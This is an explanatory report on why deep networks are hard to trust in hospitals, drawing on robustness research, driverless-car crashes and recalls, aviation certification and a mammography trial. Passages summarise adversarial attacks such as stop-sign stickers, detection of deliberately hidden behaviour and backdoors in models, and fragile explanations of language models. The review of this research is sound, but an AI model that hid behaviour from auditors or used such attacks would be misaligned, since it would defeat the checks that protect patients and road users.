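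One reason a network's answer is hard to check is the number of neurons involved. Tigges and colleagues could switch off all but the strongest 320 of 4,096 active neurons in each layer with only a small loss of performance, but that still leaves hundreds of neurons per layer for every word the model reads or writes. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The biggest model in one family needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. Facts are spread out too. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong.

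Hospitals may first benefit from interpretability through the people who supply and audit their models. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning helped an auditor find behaviour deliberately hidden in a model. This could eventually help find backdoors in models that hospitals download. However, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose. The leading teams have also become less ambitious about explaining models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from full reverse-engineering to more immediate problems, and Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic a year later.

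All these neuron studies used general-purpose models and judged success by how well researchers could describe or control them. A radiologist with a doubtful scan needs to know, before the next scan comes up, whether this output is based on the patient's lungs. Meeting that need would take a method that identifies the few neurons that mattered for one image, and a trial like Jabbour and colleagues' to test whether clinicians who see the result reject more of the network's mistakes.

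## Do the four share a cause, and does fixing one fix the others?

The way networks are trained can explain many of the failures described so far. Training lowers the average loss, and any feature that predicts the label helps, whether or not a person would recognise the feature and whether or not it predicts the label in other settings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Enhancing the Performance of Neural Networks Through Causal Discovery* that networks learn correlations instead of causes, and so pick up spurious associations, fail after small disturbances and generalise poorly. If this is right, better training might reduce several weaknesses at once, but if the weaknesses are only loosely connected, a hospital needs separate evidence on each.

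### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a simple case in which accuracy depends on fragile clues. Suppose a model must tell ill patients from healthy ones using one strong clue and 10,000 weak ones. The strong clue is +1 or −1 and is right 95% of the time. Each weak clue averages +0.03 in ill patients and −0.03 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1. One weak clue is right 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 is right 99.9% of the time, so ordinary training will rely on the average.

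An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 can make the weak clues of an ill patient look like those of a healthy one. A model that averages the weak clues then falls to about 0.1% accuracy, while a model that uses only the strong clue stays at 95%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this example no model can combine near-perfect accuracy on ordinary cases with high accuracy under attack. If a model is wrong about a share *e* of ordinary cases, its accuracy under attack is at most 19*e*, so a model that is 99% accurate on ordinary cases can't exceed 19% under attack.

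Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such clues in real photographs. With labels *y* of +1 or −1, they call a feature *f* useful but non-robust if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]<0$$

The feature agrees with the label on average, but a small change δ can reverse the agreement.

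To test whether these features matter, they gave each training photograph a random new label and altered it imperceptibly until a trained network assigned it that label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "ship". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. The alterations must therefore have contained information about real ships.

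The alterations might also have slightly changed features that people can see. In a second version, the researchers relabelled every class in a fixed way, for example all dogs as cats, so that the visible features pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7%.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, a 2023 reply, reports that networks trained without labels could hardly use these patterns, so the patterns may be shortcuts specific to training with labels. This matters for foundation models, which learn mostly from unlabelled data. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose another cause. A network that represents more features than it has units must let them overlap, so an attacker can combine many slight overlaps into a large effect. In small models that represented up to 100 features with 20 units, those with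 more overlap were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a real image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, using an indirect measure of overlap.

### Non-robust features in medical images

*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images, changing each pixel by at most 4 of the 255 brightness steps. Networks trained only on the resulting non-robust features did better than chance on all five tasks. Their balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across classes) was 59.2% on nine types of bowel tissue, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on pneumonia X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

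The team also used adversarial training to produce networks that relied mainly on robust features. The table compares the balanced accuracy of these networks with that of ordinary networks on two of the tasks. The corrupted images had faults such as blur, noise and altered contrast.

| Task and training | Clean images | Corrupted images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue, ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% | 0% |
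| Bowel tissue, adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| Retinal scans, ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% | 0% |
| Retinal scans, adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% | 59.0% |

Across the five tasks, discouraging non-robust features reduced accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 percentage points. It improved accuracy on corrupted images in every task except pneumonia, where even the network trained only on non-robust features classified corrupted images well. A pattern that an attacker can easily reverse may therefore survive blur or noise.

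The result also limits what an explanation can achieve. If a network relies on patterns that people cannot see, any explanation that makes sense to a doctor will leave out some of those patterns. In one example from Mouton and colleagues, a CT slice of a kidney, the adversarially trained network's heat map concentrated on relevant anatomy and stayed stable under attack. The ordinary network's map looked like noise and changed markedly when attacked.

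The networks were small and all of one type, and the images were only 32 pixels wide. The researchers did not train any network on the kinds of corruption used in the test, although doing so might have narrowed the gap. They also did not test images from another hospital.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

A network can learn a shortcut because the shortcut lowers the loss, as the hospital's identity did in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia study. Chance can also determine which features a network relies on. Suppose that in the training data, every patient with cloudy lung tissue had a portable X-ray and nobody else did. A model that adds a weight for each of these two features can make the same predictions with all the weight on the lungs, all of it on the machine, or any mixture. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so their random initial difference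 remains. These models would all get the same test score but behave differently at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on data like the training data. To detect this, they trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed (the number that determines a network's starting weights), then stress-tested them.

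Fifty image networks averaged 75.9% on the standard ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The standard score was a poor predictor of which network would do best on these pictures. The networks varied much less on some other tests, such as pictures with altered brightness.

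The researchers found the same problem in medical models. Ten versions of a network for diabetic eye disease varied more in AUC on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of photographs from that camera did not easily explain the difference. Two of the versions gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types but differed in reliability on the new one. Ten versions of a network for skin conditions also differed in accuracy across skin types, but the variation was hard to attribute to chance for only one type.

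For acute kidney injury, they trained 15 models on hospital records, using three network designs and five seeds for each. The models scored similarly on the standard test. They then shifted the time of day in the records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell by different amounts across the models. Two models that differed only in their seed mostly changed their decisions for different patients or at different times.

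Underspecification makes the common cause less uniform, because two networks trained on the same data can fail for different reasons. A stress test therefore gives evidence about one trained version. If a supplier retrains a model with the same data and method, the hospital cannot assume that the new version will pass the tests the old one passed. But D'Amour and colleagues also conclude, more hopefully, that if several models score equally well and one uses sound features, choosing it need not reduce accuracy.

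### Does robustness cost accuracy?

In the example with 10,000 weak clues, robustness always lowers ordinary accuracy. In real networks, however, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when training images were scarce, especially for handwritten digits. With more images the benefit shrank, and eventually the robust networks became less accurate than the ordinary ones.

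*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. In one of its fitted curves, as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the size of the change needed to fool a network falls by about two-thirds. This may be partly because a network has to be sensitive to fine detail to tell similar dog breeds apart.

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness is common but not inevitable, because it depends on the data and training method. In radiology, *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* reports no loss of accuracy when the dataset was large enough and the network used separate normalisation steps for ordinary and altered images. The researchers also checked their results on 22,433 X-rays from an external dataset. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial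 task in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds a fragile one.

### Does resistance to noise help with new data?

It is tempting to treat a noise test as a cheap substitute for testing a model at another hospital. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, examined the equivalent question for photographs, using 204 networks and 213 test conditions. Networks that are more accurate on the original test usually do better on new data too, so the researchers measured "effective robustness":

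$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here acc₁ is a network's accuracy on the original test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new data, and β is the typical accuracy on the new data of networks with the same acc₁. If networks that score 80% on the original test usually score 70% on the new data, one of them that scores 73% on the new data has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

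The new data came from ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that reproduces the original ImageNet test set. Effective robustness on these photographs had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between networks. Its correlation with robustness to adversarial attacks was −0.05, so a developer who reported excellent resistance to attacks would have told a buyer almost nothing about performance on the new photographs.

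Some kinds of robustness did carry over. Adversarially trained networks coped better with small differences between neighbouring video frames than their ordinary accuracy predicted, by an average of 6.7 points on one dataset. But they were less accurate to begin with, so ordinary networks generally still did better. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts. Even then, the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 shrank only from 8.6 to 7.5 points in the best case, and a network trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

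Mouton and colleagues' gains on corrupted scans are thus weak evidence that adversarial training would help at a second hospital. Resistance to blurred pixels also does not correct for differences in prevalence or labelling between hospitals.

### Clearer explanations can still be manipulated

Adversarial training seems to make heat maps easier to read. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of robust networks followed edges and other visible features. In the radiology study, six experienced radiologists rated the heat maps of adversarially trained networks as significantly more interpretable. Although a map that looks sensible can be misleading, as the previous section explained, the clearer maps may reflect a real difference in the features the networks use, since changing how a network is trained can alter those features.

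Small changes to an image can alter the explanation of a network's prediction without altering the prediction. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered 512 correctly classified photographs by at most 8 brightness steps per pixel, keeping the predicted label the same. After random changes of this size, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 pixels rated most important were still in the top 1,000. Deliberate changes had a larger effect, and in one picture of a trailer truck they moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck while the network still recognised the truck.

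If a doctor used such a map to decide where to take a biopsy, an attacker could misdirect the needle without changing the diagnosis, and a test that checked only for changed diagnoses would miss the attack. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the heat map may be correct both before and after the attack, because the network's sensitivity to each pixel has changed. They also show that the changes to the image that most affect the explanation can be quite different from those that most affect the answer, so protecting one does not necessarily protect the other.

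### Openness, privacy and attacks

Publishing a network's weights lets independent experts inspect it, but gives attackers everything they need to prepare a white-box attack. Keeping the weights secret offers only partial protection, because an attack designed for one network often works on others. Ilyas and colleagues suggest this happens because networks learn similar non-robust features. The team trained five types of network on altered pictures prepared with another network. The types that learned most from these pictures were also the easiest to fool with attacks designed for that other network.

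Defending a network against one attack can also make another easier. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested six ways of training networks to resist altered inputs and found that all six made it easier to work out whether a particular record had been in the training data. A hospital that adopted one of these methods to protect its diagnoses would need to check again whether the model reveals who its patients were.

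### Which results apply to recent large models?

The evidence on non-robust features, clearer gradients, privacy and the drawbacks of robustness comes mainly from image classifiers. Underspecification also appeared in BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, but is harder to study in the largest models because repeating their training is expensive.

Evidence from smaller language models is mixed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs of models with 14 million to 410 million weights and found that training generally followed a highly consistent course whatever the random seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models became more alike late in training, while those of the smallest did not. Agreement was weaker for uncommon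 words, which could matter for rare diseases. Larger models may therefore be less underspecified, but D'Amour and colleagues' models also looked alike until they were tested under unusual conditions.

Stress tests show that leading models with similar scores can have different faults. Gu and colleagues found that newer models could be at least as brittle as older ones, despite scoring higher on medical benchmarks. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max did equally well at recognising clinical urgency under stress. But when the researchers introduced contradictions into 40 cases, GPT-5 alone abandoned a correct judgement in five of them. This isn't a clean test of underspecification, because the four companies used different data and methods.

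Explanations can be fragile for language models as well as image networks. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) made tiny changes to the text given to large language models. In most of their tests, this changed the concepts that a sparse autoencoder detected without notably affecting the model's internal activity. An auditor could therefore get a different explanation of nearly the same activity.

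### How much does the common cause explain?

A network can learn to rely on any predictive feature, including a scanner's signature, a faint pixel pattern or a planted backdoor, because doing so can lower the training loss. This explains why the same network can generalise poorly, fail under attack and produce a puzzling heat map, but it does not explain every problem in the four areas. A network that used only genuine signs of pneumonia would still give wrong probabilities if the disease became rarer, and its millions of weights would still be hard to interpret. Ransomware and prompt injection also have separate causes.

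*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) proposes training models to rely on the causes of an outcome, because causes should remain predictive when conditions change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built a network around a diagram of causes and effects that experts can correct, and it predicted better than other methods on a range of standard datasets. This approach suits tables whose columns have known meanings. It is harder to apply to X-rays, where nobody has listed the variables and the visible signs are effects of the disease, not its causes. These signs can still be reliable, but only if the disease and the scanner keep producing them in the same way.

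Even after a real improvement in one respect, the others still need testing. Someone choosing between Mouton and colleagues' two bowel-tissue networks would prefer the ordinary one for clean images and the adversarially trained one if images were blurred or an attack was likely. Neither set of scores would show how well the chosen network worked on slides from another laboratory, whether it revealed whose tissue it was trained on, or whether a pathologist could tell when it was wrong.

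## What has happened in cars and aircraft?

Experience with cars and aircraft can show whether these concerns hold outside medicine. Driverless cars have covered hundreds of millions of miles, and investigators have published a second-by-second account of one early fatal crash. Aviation authorities want evidence before a system carries passengers, so work on aircraft has so far mostly concerned certification.

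### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, reconstructs the last seconds before the impact from the car's data. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

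| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
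| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's movement partly from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, several of them apparently stationary. When it consistently classified an object as a vehicle or bicycle, it assumed the object would follow its lane. Uber's design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

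A correct prediction 3.9 seconds before the impact would have left enough room to stop. The car was then 74 metres away, travelling at 44.8 mph, and could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding Uber's limits on automatic braking. When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car could no longer avoid a collision within those limits.

The software then suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the safety driver. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard when doing so would make a crash less severe but not prevent it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

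Uber relied on the safety driver to handle emergencies. She had been looking down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds before the crash, and for 34% of the time the car was moving on that trip. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off, because Uber and Volvo thought the two systems' radars would interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, this braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

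The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and that its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan.

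The changing classifications were a failure of perception, but design decisions made them much more dangerous. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, a fix that didn't require a better network. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber's cars had travelled the same route about 50,000 times before the crash, so extensive testing on a familiar road had not exposed the fault.

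The investigators could find that fault without interpreting a network's weights because the software had recorded each classification and prediction. These records showed where the process went wrong, but not why the classifier kept changing its answer. A single network that turned camera images directly into steering commands would not produce these intermediate results unless its developers added them.

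### Stickers on stop signs

No attacker was involved in Tempe, but researchers had already shown that people could tamper with the images a car's camera captures. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A network misclassified it as a different sign of their choosing in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

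That network was a classifier, which received pictures already cropped to the sign. A car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in the whole scene. The reply *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the altered signs did not fool two common detectors. Other researchers then designed attacks for detectors. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving conditions.

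Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how widely such attacks work. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four popular car models, using stickers they had designed on publicly available networks. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But some attacks worked every time against particular functions, so owners of a vulnerable model are still at risk despite the low average.

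One likely reason for the low success rate is that the cars remember a sign until they have passed it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore work at every moment when the car might detect it. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* at each of *n* independent moments, the chances of hiding a real sign and of creating a false one are

$$P_{\text{hide}}=p^n,\qquad P_{\text{create}}=1-(1-p)^n$$

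At the 84.8% success rate from the sticker experiment, the chance of hiding the sign at all 20 moments is only 3.7%. This assumes the moments are independent, but successive video frames look alike, so the true figure would be higher. The same memory makes false signs more dangerous, because an attack that creates one with a probability of only 10% at each moment would succeed at least once in 20 moments about 88% of the time.

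Some cars can also compare their sensor data with a map. Uber's test cars used detailed maps that included road signs, so they could have detected a missing stop sign. A map is less useful when the road has changed.

### Recalls and investigations

Several recent recalls by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, involved temporary changes to the road or unusual instructions to drivers. Waymo owns its cars, so a recall typically means updating their software or restricting where they can drive.

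Freeway construction zones have caused the most persistent problem. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo cars entered closed areas near Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, and that seven drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, according to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the fault to the cars failing to recognise the zones, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Perception errors may therefore explain only part of the problem, as in Tempe.

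Waymo's vehicles continued to enter closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, writes that the state acted because the incursions had continued despite corrective measures. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. In late November, it was still working on a permanent fix.

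Another recall that month concerned police officers directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions and then something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November.

It can be hard to confirm that a software fix has worked. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. According to the NTSB, which is investigating incidents in Austin, Waymo updated the software in 3,067 vehicles. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had failed, because most of the reported violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update.

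On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of a Texas road with a 40 mph limit, leading to a recall of up to 3,791 vehicles, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). The car had at least partly detected the water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that, on faster roads, the software might slow the car without stopping it after detecting a lane too flooded to cross.

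Cars that share software also share its faults. Seven Waymo cars made the same kind of mistake with cones in one day, whereas we can infer little about the next human driver from one who misreads a row of cones. Waymo could also take all its cars off the freeways at once, which no authority could do with careless human drivers.

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving requires a driver to supervise it. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million cars with the system. Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost of a Xinhua report, says the agency was examining 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In June 2026, TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reported on another investigation, into a crash in which a Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident. The driver told deputies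 that a driving assistance system was on. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that the agency is also reviewing a petition about Tesla's robotaxis. None of these inquiries is itself a finding that the software was at fault.

### How often do driverless cars crash?

Recalls show which mistakes the cars make, but not whether the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo publishes its own comparison, based on the crash reports it must send to NHTSA. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published a separate analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

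| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | About 50 million, from 2021 to 2024 |
| Crashes with injuries | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes people would normally report to police | Not a main measure | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injuries or deaths | 95% fewer | Not a main measure |

A fair comparison requires adjusting the data on both sides. Companies report crashes that most drivers would not, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. IIHS therefore reviewed 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and kept the 22% that a reasonable person would probably have reported to the police. Of the crashes it kept, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

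Waymo instead adjusts the human figures for unreported crashes. It assumes that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, and estimates that human drivers would have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for its own cars. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo also uses a statistical model to adjust for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

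The two analyses agree closely on injuries, but they are not fully independent because both rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. Results also vary by city, with IIHS finding 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where it had little data. The human average includes drunk and tired drivers, so a sober, alert driver would be harder to beat.

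The 95% figure is based on about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. A count of three is small enough for chance to matter, so the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%, assuming the human figure is exact. There is too little data to compare deaths separately, because at the US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only about three in 271 million miles.

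These figures are strong evidence that a system containing deep networks can be safer than people on ordinary city streets. They don't show whether Waymo's cars are safe on freeways, because Waymo's comparison excludes them. They also exclude dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus. The figures cover only one company, and IIHS could not calculate rates for other driverless fleets because those companies do not publish their mileage.

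### Certifying a network for an aircraft

Commercial aviation has set a much higher safety standard. The National Academies calculate from 2022 figures that a person could take one jet flight every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. The way aviation software is developed contributes to this record. The process is often drawn as a V, in which engineers refine requirements into a design and then code down one side, and test each level on the way up the other.

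Under DO-178C, the main software standard, engineers must trace code to requirements. For the most critical software, their tests must also execute every statement and show that each condition in a decision can affect the result on its own. These checks help engineers find code that is untested or has no purpose.

A trained network can formally satisfy these rules without giving much assurance. The program that runs it may consist of a few loops that multiply and add numbers, and a test with a single input can execute almost all of that code. An engineer can trace the loops to a requirement to "run the network correctly", but the network's behaviour depends on its weights.

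The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing an additional process called learning assurance. Its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, turns the V into a W by adding steps for data and training. The developer first defines the network's operating domain, meaning the range of conditions and inputs it must handle. For a network that finds runways in camera images, this might include distance, angle, weather and time of day. The developer must then show that the data cover this domain, document the training, and test the trained model for generalisation and robustness. The developer also tests the version installed on the aircraft's computer, because converting a model to run on different hardware can change its outputs.

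In its guidance, EASA also asks developers to state a numerical limit on how much worse the network may do on new data. Defining the operating domain carefully makes the assumptions behind this limit easier to check, but engineers may still miss relevant conditions. For example, Waymo's cars could drive on freeways but couldn't reliably get through every lane closure.

The guidance treats explainability as two separate needs. Engineers and accident investigators need records and analyses that help them understand what the system did. Pilots and air traffic controllers need information they can understand in time to act on it. A detailed heat map might help an engineer after a flight but distract a pilot during a landing.

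The process is unfinished. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI and took comments on them until February 2026. EASA's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, but leaves out more autonomous systems and reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. Such learning can generalise poorly. The National Academies describe a drone controller that beat a champion human pilot by half a second, but was easily outperformed by human champions once the racetrack had changed slightly.

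### Proving properties of a collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows what mathematical proof can add. It gives one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn or strong right turn. Engineers had calculated the advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in less than three megabytes.

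Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It has 300 hidden units and gives each piece of advice a score, and the system chooses the advice with the lowest score. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested whether the networks would ever fail to warn of an obvious danger. For a set *X* of situations in which another aircraft is close, almost straight ahead and approaching, they wanted to prove that

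$$s_{\text{clear}}(x)>\min_a s_a(x)\quad\text{for every }x\in X$$

Here $s_a(x)$ is the score for advice *a*. If the inequality holds, some other advice always has a lower score than "clear of conflict", so the network never gives the all-clear in these situations.

The proof relies on each unit either passing on its sum or giving zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the whole network is a linear formula that standard methods can search for a counterexample. With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the program rules out large groups of them at once.

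Katz and colleagues proved this property for all 42 networks they tested it on. For another property, the program found a situation in which a network gave advice it should not have given. Some proofs took more than a day, but newer programs can solve most of these problems in seconds.

A network with few inputs is easier to check because the program can also divide the range of possible situations into pieces. Cutting the range of each of the five inputs into ten parts gives 100,000 pieces, which a computer can check one by one. For a 224 by 224 X-ray, cutting the brightness range of each pixel into only two parts would give so many pieces that the number has 15,105 digits. X-ray networks also have far more units than the five-input network.

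The meaning of the inputs matters as much as their number. An engineer can define "an aircraft is approaching from straight ahead" as limits on distance, angle and speed, but pneumonia has no such definition in pixels. ACAS Xu's developers could also compare the networks' advice with the known answers in the original table, which has no equivalent for X-rays.

Even for ACAS Xu, the proof covers only how the network responds to a given set of numbers. It does not show that the sensors measured those numbers correctly or that an aircraft following a series of instructions will avoid a collision.

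### What is different in a hospital?

A car's next measurements may correct a network's mistake, but the car may have to act before a person can take over. A radiologist has more time to check the network's answer, but the network may have only one image, and running it again on that image gives the same answer.

Cars can also combine cameras, radar and lidar, which detect objects in physically different ways. This is a stronger safeguard than having a second network read the same X-ray, but extra sensors help only if the software uses them well. In Tempe, radar and lidar detected Herzberg several seconds before the crash, but the software did not respond in time.

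Operators of cars and aircraft can define where a system may work and enforce those limits. Uber's software could start only on roads the company had mapped, and Waymo withdrew from freeways within days of California's ban. A hospital can likewise restrict a network to adults or to one type of scanner, but it can't easily exclude patients with an undiagnosed rare disease.

Failures on the road are also easier to count than failures in medicine. A collision usually leaves damage and a recording, and since 2021 US companies have had to report crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA. If a network misses a case of pneumonia, the patient may return sicker a few days later without anyone connecting this to the network.

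## Do the weaknesses show up as harm to patients?

Hospitals seldom trace a missed diagnosis back to software, so the most reliable evidence comes from trials that follow patients treated with and without the software. Recalls and injury reports cover many more devices but rarely establish why something went wrong.

### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a deep learning product. The software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Two radiologists read the mammograms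 with the top score of 10, and one read the rest.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The two groups had the same specificity, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms. An earlier analysis of the trial, cited in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, found that AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%, in a specialty that is short of staff.

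Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, tend to be more aggressive, and some are tumours that the screening missed. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group. That is 12% fewer with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20% or more, which it narrowly did. The trial therefore shows that AI support is not much worse than double reading on this measure, but does not show that it is better.

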